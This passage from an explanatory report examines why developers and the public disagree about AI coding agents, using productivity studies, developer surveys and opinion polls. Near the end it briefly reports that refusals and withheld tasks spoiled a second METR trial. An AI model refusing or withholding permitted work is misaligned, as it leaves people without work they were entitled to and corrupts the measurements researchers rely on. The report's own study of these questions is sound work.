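O'Shei suggests using heavyweight models only when cheaper ones fail. That suits easy work, but in the example, trying the cheap model once before the frontier model raises the average cost of a hard task from $233 to $261. Saving money therefore depends on recognising hard tasks in advance.

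According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, the cost of a task falls enormously once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. A developer who last compared open and closed models in the spring may now be paying frontier prices for work that an open model can do.

### Three months behind

Open-weight models have become much better than the free AI many people remember. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far they trail closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

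On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind. Fable 5.2 led overall with 368.

The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. When Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, the gap was only 64 days. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the best existing models could be larger.

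Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI's index shows an average gap of four months since January 2026. Barry puts the lag on cybersecurity at 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Contamination of the public benchmarks may explain the difference. If so, Raschka's estimate of three months probably understates the gap on unfamiliar work.

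Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It says either kind "does the job" for tasks under eight hours, which is too generous to open models. By Mozilla's own ratio, when the best closed model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, an open one has a horizon of about seven hours and would fail about half of seven-hour tasks.

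A lag of three or four months is too short to explain the widest disagreements about AI. Someone who tries Kimi K3.1 Pro in a good harness today will have a much better idea of what agents can do than someone who remembers a free chatbot from 2025. "Free" and "open-weight" also mean different things, since companies offer free access to closed models, and running a large open-weight model can cost a lot.

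### Every study tests old models

Researchers can test only the models that exist when they collect their data, and they then need time to analyse and publish the results. Becker and colleagues note that METR's first trial used data from February to June 2025, so people who cite the slowdown it found now, in December 2026, are describing tools well over a year old. Chen and Stratton's company data also end before Fable 5 existed.

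Even quick studies fall behind the latest models. Fable 5, the better of the two models in METR's pilot, came out on 9 June 2026. By the time METR published the pilot on 30 November, Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and anybody could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index.

Supporters of agents can therefore always object, correctly, that a disappointing study tested old models. Whether that matters depends on the finding. A finding that agents can't complete a task may be out of date within months, as Carlini's compiler showed. A shortage of reviewers could persist through several new models. In Hua's data, five successive upgrades made no clear difference to how much work developers merged.

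Much of the apparent disagreement disappears when people name the model and the date. It can be true both that the models of early 2025 slowed developers down and that replacing Opus 4.6 with Fable 5 made them much faster. The two findings contradict each other only when they are shortened to "AI slows developers down" and "AI nearly doubles their speed".

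## Why do developers split into camps?

Developers disagree about coding agents partly because they work on different code and face different pressures from their employers. Some also object to AI for reasons unrelated to how well it works. People on both sides probably also state opinions partly to show which group they belong to (in-group signalling), but most of the evidence for this is indirect.

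### When being wrong costs nothing

Suppose a developer is thinking of posting that coding agents are useless. The approval of their followers is worth *a* to them, being wrong would cost them *c*, and the chance that they are wrong is *p*. If they care about nothing else, posting pays whenever

*a* > *p* × *c*

Suppose someone who posts a claim gains 5 points from approval and loses 1 point if the claim is wrong. They come out ahead even if the claim is certainly false. If they lose 20 points for being wrong, they come out ahead on average only when the chance of being wrong is below 25%, so evidence can change their decision to post. Opinions about AI on social media mostly resemble the first case, including the opinion that agents make everyone ten times as productive. A manager deciding whether to buy agents for 500 engineers is closer to the second case.

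People who post to send a signal may believe everything they post, but choose the true things that their friends like to hear. Identity-protective reasoning also affects what people believe. The idea is that people judge evidence in ways that protect their standing in a group they care about. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and colleagues introduced it in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007), a study of how about 1,800 Americans saw risks such as guns and pollution.

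Their best-known experiment came later, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). Some participants saw results from an invented trial of a skin cream. Among users, 223 got better and 75 got worse, while among non-users, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Users did worse, since 75% of them improved compared with 84% of non-users, but this is easy to miss because more users improved in total. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a handgun ban on crime. People who were good with numbers were better at interpreting the skin cream results, but on the handgun ban they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics. As a result, the most numerate people on opposing political sides disagreed more about the handgun results than the least numerate did.

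That last finding is in doubt. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) repeated the test in a large US sample and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. Such experiments are also hard to interpret, as Tappin, Pennycook and Rand explain in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020). Political opponents start with different beliefs as well as different loyalties, and it is reasonable to check a result more carefully if it contradicts what one already has grounds to believe. A developer who has lost two days to an agent's bugs should be harder to persuade with a success story, whatever their friends think. The experiments also concerned American politics, and a preference for writing code by hand is probably a weaker identity than membership of a party.

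### How would signalling look different from belief?

Someone who is mainly signalling has little reason to bet on their opinion or give a date by which it should come true. They might also keep repeating a finding after learning that it was corrected, or say different things to different audiences.

In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues paid some Americans small sums for correct answers to factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagreed. The payments cut the gap between the two parties' answers by more than half, which suggests that many people had been answering to support their party rather than to report what they thought.

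None of these signs is conclusive about any one person. A sincere sceptic may dislike gambling or may not have seen the correction, and it can be sensible to discuss bugs with colleagues and costs with a manager.

Some people in the debate about agents look sincere by these standards. The sceptic on Ask HN offered to bet money on a timed comparison. The engineer who wrote to Cal Newport became an enthusiast after trying Claude Code, then returned mostly to hand-coding after two crashes. Both changes of mind followed experiences at work, though *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* can't show how many others are like this.

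### Sarcasm on Reddit, bug reports on GitHub

Researchers have studied what developers write about AI, but the picture depends heavily on where they look.

In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News. "AI slop" is a scornful name for low-quality material mass-produced with AI. The researchers used 15 labels to classify what the posts said. Fourteen covered topics, such as the burden on reviewers or the loss of craft, and one covered a tone of sarcastic scepticism, including irony, mock enthusiasm and absurd exaggeration. Claude Code applied the labels, and one of the researchers then checked them all and changed 234.

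About 16% of the labelled posts (155 of 978) expressed sarcastic scepticism. More posts discussed the incentives that produce slop (256), the limits of AI tools (227) and ways to reduce the problem (226). The researchers applied the sarcasm label alongside the topic labels, so a sarcastic post could also contain an argument. One poster complained of 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers, and such a specific complaint suggests a real problem.

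The 16% doesn't measure signalling, because the researchers didn't test whether the posters believed what they wrote, and there is no figure for how sarcastic programmers are about other subjects. The researchers found the posts by searching for "ai slop", a phrase that people who like AI seldom use, and dropped one thread because it was about using AI successfully. These choices make sense in a study of slop, but they mean the posts can't show how common hostility to AI is.

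The issues people file about a code editor give a very different impression. Rumriankit, Monden and colleagues (2026), in *How Developers Discuss Generative AI*, examined issues about Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's popular editor. In a hand-checked sample of 169 AI-related issues, 49.1% were about fixing bugs and 20.7% about productivity and workflow. Only four issues (2.4%) concerned hallucination, where AI invents things, and none concerned code review. People reported agents that wouldn't start, failed sign-ins and bills that looked wrong.

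But an issue tracker is for reporting faults in a product, and maintainers would probably close an issue that called AI a fraud. People who refuse to use AI also have no reason to report bugs in it. One person labelled the sample with help from an AI, so the percentages are rough, though the contrast with Reddit is too large for labelling errors to explain.

Developers seem to disagree less when they explain how agents affect their teams. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) sampled 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads and mapped 67 links between causes and effects, marking only three as contested. Its main conclusion is that agents can make software better or worse, depending on a team's expertise and how it organises review. If so, an enthusiast on a strong team and a sceptic on a struggling one may both be right.

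The sample can't show how many developers hold each view, because the researchers deliberately searched for opposing opinions. They used three AI readers, one neutral, one critical and one appreciative. They also warn that such writing over-represents vocal early adopters and includes some advocacy by companies that sell tools.

### How many developers trust AI?

A survey can reach people who never post online. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* has 30,903 responses, 14,428 of which include an answer about attitudes to AI tools.

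| View of using AI tools at work | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Very favourable | 31.6% |
| Somewhat favourable | 30.4% |
| Neutral | 15.3% |
| Somewhat unfavourable | 14.6% |
| Very unfavourable | 6.9% |
| Not sure | 1.2% |

Supporters outnumber opponents by nearly three to one, and about 60% of people chose one of the three middle answers, so developers don't seem to form two equal camps. Someone who reads only threads about slop would probably think the 6.9% were a much larger group.

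Developers haven't always viewed AI more favorably as they have used it more. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of developers used AI in 2023 and 79% in 2025. The share with a positive view fell from over 70% to 60% over the same period, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. The 62% with a positive view in 2026 is therefore a small recovery.

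Stack Overflow also reports that trust in AI's output rose from 31% to more than 87% in a year, but most of that increase may come from a change in the question's wording. The 2025 figure measured trust in the accuracy of AI's output, whereas the 2026 question let people attach conditions. The 87% includes the 48% who trust AI when they can easily verify its output and the 16% who trust it only for low-risk tasks. Someone who said in 2025 that they didn't trust AI could have chosen either of those answers in 2026 without changing their mind. The other 23% trust it for many tasks, including 7% who would trust it with important decisions. Supporters and sceptics could therefore cite very different figures, 87% or 7%, from the same question.

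In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 71% of daily AI users view it favourably. Regular use may improve people's opinion of AI, or people who already like it may use it more.

The sample isn't representative of all developers either. Waters (2026), in *Stack Overflow Survey*, notes that respondents to the 2025 survey came mainly through Stack Overflow's own channels. If respondents to the 2026 survey came the same way, it may have missed some of the heaviest AI users, since many developers now take simple questions to a chatbot instead of the site.

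### "See, I told you so"

Both camps reacted to METR's finding that experienced developers took 19% longer when using AI in early 2025. METR feared that people would overgeneralise the result, so it considered mentioning only the developers' overestimate of their speed-up in the title of its main chart, because the evidence for that was stronger. It kept the slowdown in the title because it had measured a real effect, and added as much context as would fit because it expected many people to see only the chart.

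Recht (2025) summed up the reaction on Twitter as "Bro, that's clearly wrong" and on Bluesky as "See, I told you so". The sceptic Gary Marcus announced the result as breaking news and called it "shocking" (*AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*, 2025). A page on Bucknell University's website, *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they’re faster*, expresses a wish that the paper would reach the chief executives of AI companies. By contrast, Willison suggested that the tools take a lot of practice, a hypothesis that protects a favourable view of them but is also reasonable.

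Not everyone judged the study according to which side they were on. *No Satisfaction* (2025), though written by a sceptic, accepted that the study's methods had flaws and called for programmers to learn to run better experiments. Recht reports that even on Bluesky, Akhil Rao pointed out that the margin of error came very close to zero. Recht considers the tools "incredibly useful" but the promised gains far too optimistic. His own objection to the statistics was that developers chose the order of their tasks, so practice or tiredness from one task could affect the time taken on the next.

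The attention developers give to different studies may reveal more about the divide than their arguments do. *AI hype is 80% real* reports that METR's paper scored 775 points on Hacker News, while much larger earlier trials that found gains got less than half as much discussion among programmers. The essay attributes this difference to existing biases. But a surprising result is also more newsworthy than an expected one, and METR tested newer tools than the earlier trials did.

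In February 2026 METR published its update, with estimates that leaned towards a speed-up but were too unreliable to show its size. Some people presented the 18% saving as a firm finding, and others retold the update in different, incompatible ways. In *That one study that proves developers using AI are deluded*, a discussion on the forum Tildes, a user of agents complained that nobody had read the first study, then said the follow-up had found "the opposite effect". They quoted METR's warnings at length, but treated them only as reasons to think the gain was even larger. *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* describes how both sides misused the original result and admits that the new data are weak, but still concludes that the tools have brought a major change. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* presented the same failed experiment under a headline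 saying that AI "might be making them worse", although METR thought a speed-up likely.

The original finding also kept circulating in some places after it was corrected. In April 2026, *Reading the METR Productivity Study* (2026) complained that people were still using it to argue against tools that METR hadn't tested. But many people may not have heard of the correction. In *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, a blogger remembers the slowdown being "all over the place" but found the update only later, and shared it straight away. These individual posts don't show how many people in either camp knew of the correction and ignored it.

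The Tildes discussion was better than its title suggests. A developer named bme replied that they felt "gaslit", because Claude had repeatedly failed to split up a large download in their project. The original poster agreed that agents can be maddening, said that people who urge developers to run ten at once are either lying or ignorant, and gave advice on keeping sessions short. Bme later asked for more tips.

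### Token legends

Some enthusiasts also signal their allegiance by using a lot of tokens. In *The Pulse*, Gergely, who writes the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, describes a leaderboard that a Meta employee built. It ranked more than 85,000 colleagues by token use and gave out titles such as "Token Legend", and people ran extra agents in parallel to climb it. Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. Engineers there told Gergely that the top users were producing throwaway work.

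This is better evidence of signalling than a sarcastic post, because people deliberately raised a number that others could see. Doing so cost them little, since Meta paid for the tokens. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, encouraged such spending. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying that their best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". If so, the tokens were well worth the money, but the amount spent doesn't show that the engineer was that much more productive.

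Developers who fear a manager can behave the same way as those who want to belong. A Microsoft engineer told Gergely that they asked the AI questions already answered in the documentation and had it build prototypes they meant to throw away. The engineer wanted to avoid looking like someone who used too little AI, not to top the leaderboard. Salesforce showed its staff a minimum expected spend, which at one point was $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. Fortune reported in April 2026 that Meta would make "AI-driven impact" a core expectation of employees that year.

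The Microsoft engineer's account comes from only one person, but it is one of the clearest examples on either side of somebody acting differently for different audiences. The engineer looked like an enthusiastic user on their dashboard but told a journalist that they could often do the work much faster by hand.

Some companies have tried to curb excessive AI use. Shopify renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard", and its head of engineering looks into what the biggest spenders are building. Fortune reported in July that Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month. It also reported that an Amazon executive had asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

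Social pressure can also keep supporters quiet. In January, Willison (2026) was glad that somebody had been "brave enough" to publish Sanfilippo's post in favour of AI, though he also thought much of the hostility among developers was justified. *AI hype is 80% real* argues that skilled users hide their methods because talking about AI can hurt their careers. If so, public discussion makes agents look less useful than they are. But this is hard to check, because people with no results to show would also stay quiet.

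### Different code, different bosses

Much of the division would exist even if developers ignored each other's opinions, because they have had different results with the tools. Among the comments on *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, one developer says that Claude Code was good at starting a new project but failed every time on their company's complicated reinsurance software, where a change for their biggest ticket worked in one case and broke all the others. Another commenter, who builds mostly new products with Claude Code, says they all run well and a few bring in real revenue.

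Skills matter as well, although "you're using it wrong" can be an easy way to dismiss any bad result. The employer also matters. In *Is Successful Agentic Coding a Delusion?*, Grimm says a colleague suggested that some organisations are set up in a way that makes success with agents impossible. A report by the company Multitudes, described in Scientific American, found changes in engineers' working hours. Interviews suggested that employers now expected more output and that people were working longer to deliver it. That could make developers resent AI even if it helped them with every task.

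Honest researchers can sometimes reach opposite findings from the same data because they choose different, equally defensible definitions. Agarwal and colleagues compared how independently people review code from agents and from humans on GitHub. Agents' pull requests get more independent review than human ones if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author.

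Non-users also give practical reasons. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) reports the answers of 38 people who used no generative AI for software work. About 23% said they lacked the skills or the time, 21% saw no need for it, and 19% thought it wasn't good enough. These answers don't rule out social motives, because the sample is tiny and few people would say in a survey that they avoid AI because their friends disapprove.

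### Objecting to tools that work

Some critics accept that agents work, and programmers who fear for their jobs have more reason to worry if agents are good. Ars Technica's *Developers say AI coding tools work* (January 2026) describes developers who are worried because the tools work as promised.

Ethical objections can also be independent of how well AI performs. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) categorizes the ethical reasons that scientists who program gave for not using AI. Of 74 coded reasons, 25 concerned the environment and 24 the practices of AI companies, such as how they train their models. Only 18 were about mistrust of AI's output or large amounts of bad code, so a better model wouldn't address most of the objections. The survey doesn't show how common these objections are among professional developers.

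Developers' attachment to their craft is harder to separate from their views of how well agents perform. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *To Copilot and Beyond*, surveyed 860 developers at Microsoft, who wanted AI to take over the work surrounding their craft but not the craft itself. What they counted as craft depended on which parts of the job they saw as central to their professional identity. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that identity shapes attitudes to AI. But it covers what developers want AI to do, and they can want to keep a task without misjudging how well an agent does it. Some reasons for keeping a task are also practical. One commenter on Newport's post fixed a bug with Fable, reviewed the code for days, and then could barely explain the fix to their manager.

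Grimm shares many of the ethical worries and asks critics not to turn them into the claim that agents don't work. People may do this without noticing, because "it doesn't work" is a simpler argument than one about electricity or employment. An experiment could test this by giving developers with different ethical views the same results and paying them for interpreting them accurately.

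## Is the wider public polarised?

More Americans are negative than positive about AI, and a large group is in between, so the public is not split into two equal camps. Democrats have become somewhat more worried than Republicans, but opinions tend to differ more by how often people use AI than by party. Nearly all the polling is about AI in general, and most of it covers whether AI is good rather than whether it works, so it provides little evidence of what the public thinks of coding agents.

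### Four things people call polarisation

Opinions can cluster at two extremes, with few people in between. An average can hide this pattern, so showing it requires the full distribution of answers.

Opinions can also sort by party, and detecting this requires survey results for each party over several years. Suppose a town has 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, and half of each group opposes AI. If 45 Democrats and 5 Republicans oppose it a year later, the town is far more divided by party, though it still has 50 opponents.

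A third kind, which political scientists call affective polarisation, is dislike of the people on the other side. Pollsters can measure it by asking people how warmly they feel towards those who disagree with them. Finally, experts and the public can hold different views, which researchers can show only by asking both groups the same question.

The table compares two invented polls with a real one. The real poll, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 1,320 US adults in June and July about AI's impact on the country over the next ten years.

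| Expected impact | Invented poll A | Invented poll B | Annenberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 10% | 45% | 21% |
| Somewhat negative | 20% | 5% | 18% |
| Equally positive and negative | 40% | 0% | 35% |
| Somewhat positive | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Very positive | 10% | 45% | 8% |
| Not sure | 0% | 0% | 8% |

If answers count from −2 for very negative to +2 for very positive, both invented polls average zero. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average, is 1.1 in poll A and 1.9 in poll B, where the maximum is 2. Leaving out people who weren't sure, the Annenberg answers have an average of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so they look much more like poll A, shifted towards the negative side. More people chose "very negative" than "somewhat negative", which creates a small cluster at the negative extreme, but there is no matching cluster of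 enthusiasts.

### One public, several questions

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys that used random samples, and leaves out polls anyone can sign up for. Negative views outnumber positive ones in all five, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the question.

When Pew asked 3,488 adults in June how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, 52% said more concerned than excited, 9% said more excited than concerned, and 37% said equally both. Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives, and 55% said harm while 34% said good. Pew's result alone suggests that hardly anybody likes AI, while Quinnipiac's looks more like two camps. The questions differ in several ways, but much of the difference is probably because Quinnipiac offered no middle answer,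 so people with mixed feelings had to choose a side or give no opinion.

Strong feelings about AI are mostly negative. Roser reports that in an Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults in October, 17% called it "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

The AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults in late September about the pace of AI development. Of these, 64% said it was too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The majority who chose "too fast" do not necessarily oppose AI, since someone who hopes it will cure diseases may still want more time for safety checks.

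Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". "Could potentially" sets a low bar, and a person who puts the risk at 1% might reasonably be somewhat concerned. But respondents also accepted a trade-off for safety: 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

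Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether they are more concerned than excited about AI, with a small change of wording after the first year. *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (Pew Research Center, 2026) shows that the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has barely moved since. Coding agents went from early failures to everyday tools during those three years, so they don't seem to have changed public attitudes much in either direction. Gallup (2026) found more change on its own questions. Attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults.

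### Party, age and use

Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to be mainly concerned about AI, reversing the earlier pattern. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that in Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned. The two parties were level in 2025, and by June 2026, 56% of Democrats were mainly concerned, compared with 49% of Republicans.

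Part of the reason may be who is in power. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024, but moved apart as the Trump administration promoted AI and cut regulation. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a similar reversal in confidence that the government can regulate AI. A new president could change people's answers to that question even if their opinion of AI stayed the same.

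The gap between Democrats and Republicans varies with the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in September, a gap of 24 points. In the Annenberg survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected a negative impact on the country, a difference that could be due to chance. In the AP-NORC poll, majorities of both parties agreed despite the 22-point gap between them.

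Opposition can also grow without becoming more partisan. The share of respondents who opposed new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, which had mostly the same respondents. It rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. In ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, the political scientist Matt Levendusky says that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do". If he is right, opinions could quickly divide along party lines once politicians take clearer sides.

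Young adults now share the general worry about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 55% of people under 30 were more concerned than excited, the first majority in that age group. In the Annenberg survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected a negative impact, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over.

The widest of these gaps in the Annenberg survey is between people who use AI and people who don't. Among those who hadn't used it in the past month, 54% expected a negative impact and 9% a positive one. Among those who had used it many times or almost every day, 29% expected a negative impact and 29% a positive one. As with developers, it isn't clear whether using AI improves people's opinion of it. Even among frequent users, 63% think the government has done too little to regulate AI.

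Occupation is harder to study. da Costa's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans in which half of college graduates used AI regularly and graduates were also the most worried about their jobs. But a degree is a poor proxy for occupation. If one adult in a hundred is a programmer, a survey the size of Annenberg's would include about 13 programmers, and the margin of error for their answers would be at least 27 points either way. Evidence about programmers therefore has to come from developer surveys, though these rarely use random samples.

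### More optimism abroad

Americans are more negative about AI than people in most other countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) adds that worry was high in Western countries. Ipsos found a similar pattern across 32 countries in 2026, where people in Asia and Latin America were more excited and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that most Americans see AI's effect on society so far as mixed, while 35% call it negative and 10% positive.

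### Do people dislike the other side?

There is little evidence either way, because pollsters have mostly asked about AI, the companies that make it and the politicians who might regulate it. Quinnipiac found in September that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who distrusts those few powerful people may still get on well with a neighbour who uses ChatGPT.

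Individual accounts do describe friction. Bender and Muldowney (2026), who are critics of AI, write in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”* that users often hear criticism of the technology as an accusation that they are bad people, "and tensions flare". Bender and Muldowney are describing arguments they took part in or watched, so their account can't show how common such tension is.

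The gap between experts and the public is easy to exaggerate. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 62% of developers viewed AI tools at work favourably, whereas only 18% of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to be good for the country. These are different questions, and answers depend heavily on the topic. When Annenberg asked in the spring about medical research, 57% of the public expected a positive impact. Asking both groups the same question is also difficult. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Pew's Eileen Yam explains that surveys of the public have to avoid technical terms, and that on some questions around a fifth of people answer "not sure".

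### Disliking AI and doubting that it works

Public hostility to AI seems to come partly from people who think it is capable, so the polls don't support the claim, sometimes made, that this hostility is a sign the tools are overrated. In the Annenberg survey, 58% expected AI to be bad for jobs, and they presumably think it can do some of the work. The 73% in Quinnipiac's poll who were concerned about human survival presumably also think AI is capable.

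Polls about AI-written software are rare. *Vibe Coding Statistics*, from the consumer website All About Cookies, reports that 57% of Americans have heard of vibe coding (describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it) and 13% have tried it. Both figures are probably too high, because the sample seems to contain too many AI users. The site reports that 83% of Americans use AI at least weekly, but only 59% of Annenberg's respondents had used it even "a few times" in the past month. The vibe coding figures also don't measure whether the software was any good.

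The general polls are most relevant to coding agents on policy. Voters who want slower development, stricter rules or fewer data centres could make agents scarcer or more expensive. Most respondents have no experience with which to judge whether agents save time or write reliable code, so polling more people wouldn't help answer those questions.

### Doubters, power users and resisters

Axios' *The three realities of AI* describes three camps instead of two. Power users run agents around the clock. Doubters still think of AI as a glitchy chatbot, and Karpathy also attributes the disagreement to this view. Resisters understand AI and want nothing to do with it.

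Axios supports this account with posts by people in the technology industry, an Anthropic report on experienced users, and news of protests and two attacks, one on the home of OpenAI's chief executive. The groups aren't based on a survey, so the article doesn't show how large they are or how many people belong to none of them.

The definitions also overlap, because they depend on how much people use AI, how capable they think it is, and whether they want it. A programmer who runs agents all day and dreads losing their job could be both a power user and a resister. Multiplying Annenberg's figures for each user group by the group's size gives a rough idea of who is missing.

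| Use of AI in the past month | Expect positive impact | Equal | Expect negative impact | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many times or almost daily | 10% of all adults | 13% | 10% | 2% |
| A few times or less | 6% | 18% | 18% | 3% |
| None | 2% | 5% | 11% | 3% |

The hopeful frequent users in the top left most closely match Axios's power users, though most of them probably use chatbots rather than agents. Just as many people use AI that often but expect it to do harm. The two largest groups, at 18% each, use AI occasionally and expect either mixed or bad results, and many of them would fit none of the three camps. The table doesn't show doubters because Annenberg didn't ask how capable people think AI is.

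### Transformative but slow

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) separates the question of whether AI has the potential to transform society from the question of whether human and organisational obstacles will limit how quickly it does. A two-sided debate tends to merge these questions.

Many AI company chief executives take AI's potential seriously but not the obstacles. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who expect the same overwhelming technology but want to slow it down. Others see the obstacles clearly but treat existing professions and institutions as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues take both the potential and the obstacles seriously. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They ask how to make testing faster, rather than dismissing the trials or treating their length as fixed.

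*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so calling AI normal isn't a halfway position on how much it matters. Applied to software, the position is that agents can be very good at writing code while firms take years to reorganise around them. This fits the finding that commits have risen much more than releases.

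Kapoor and colleagues also argue that too few people work from this position, and that this has polarised the communities that take only the technology or only the obstacles seriously. They offer no measurements of those communities, and they had a reason to emphasise the shortage because they were announcing a new research organisation to address it. Their view would look weaker if agents learned to do the reviewing, planning and testing that now delay work. They expect models to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between tasks a computer can check and open-ended ones. They report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by frontier agents.

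Their two questions don't cover whether people want the change, which is what most public polls measure. Two people could agree that agents will transform software work slowly, yet one could welcome the change while the other campaigned against a local data centre.

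## What evidence would settle the disagreement?

Better experiments could settle most of the argument about speed within months, and much of the argument about shipped software within a year or two. Both sides would first have to agree on what to measure and on which results would change their minds. Experiments can't settle how big a change must be to count as "transformative".

More studies like the existing ones wouldn't help much, because their results are hard to combine. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or something related to it. A typical paper used about five. Even for the time a task takes, some researchers reported minutes, some percentages, and others asked developers how strongly they agreed that AI made them faster. If one study finds a saving of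 20 minutes and another finds an average agreement of 4 out of 5, a reader can conclude only that both suggest AI saves time. Wittig and colleagues therefore judged that they couldn't calculate an average effect across the studies.

Counted by direction, 63% of the results were positive and 10% were negative. But 71% of the results based on developers' perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measurements. Some survey questions can't record harm, because a developer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that it made no difference or that it made things worse.

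It is also hard to work out why studies disagree. Of the 27 papers that examined productivity explicitly, 12 didn't discuss any other factor that might have influenced their results, such as the developers' experience or the difficulty of the tasks. Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem by agreeing on a short list of outcomes that every trial of a given disease should report. Software researchers could do the same, and could always state which model and harness they studied, and when.

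### What would count for and against each claim?

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | An agent completes a hard task that somebody chose in advance, and strangers can check the result | Many well-funded attempts fail, using the best models and several harnesses |
| Reliability | Reviewers accept nearly all of an agent's changes on tasks drawn by lot from a firm's backlog, and few faults appear in the next six months | Reviewers reject or later undo a large share of changes that passed the tests |
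| Speed | Developers whom chance assigns to use agents spend far fewer hours on the same tasks, including checking and repairs | The hours are about the same, and the margin of error rules out a saving above 10% |
| Value | Employers who could lose agents pay much more than the agents cost in order to keep them | Judges who don't know who used AI rate a month's output no higher |
| Shipped software | Teams that get agents by lottery deliver more features that customers use | Two years after adoption, and after changes to how teams review code, customers get no more than before |
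| Jobs and the economy | Employment or wages diverge between firms that got agents early by chance and firms that got them late | They stay together, and the margin of error rules out even a small difference |

A study that finds no effect counts against a claim only if it was precise enough to detect the claimed effect. The company data described earlier, for example, ruled out a large increase in finished work but not an increase of 5% or 10%.

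The claim about capability can lose only if it comes with a date, because somebody can always say that the next model will manage.

### Six designs and their drawbacks

After refusals and withheld tasks spoiled its second trial, METR suggested several alternatives, including the first three in this table.

| Design | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
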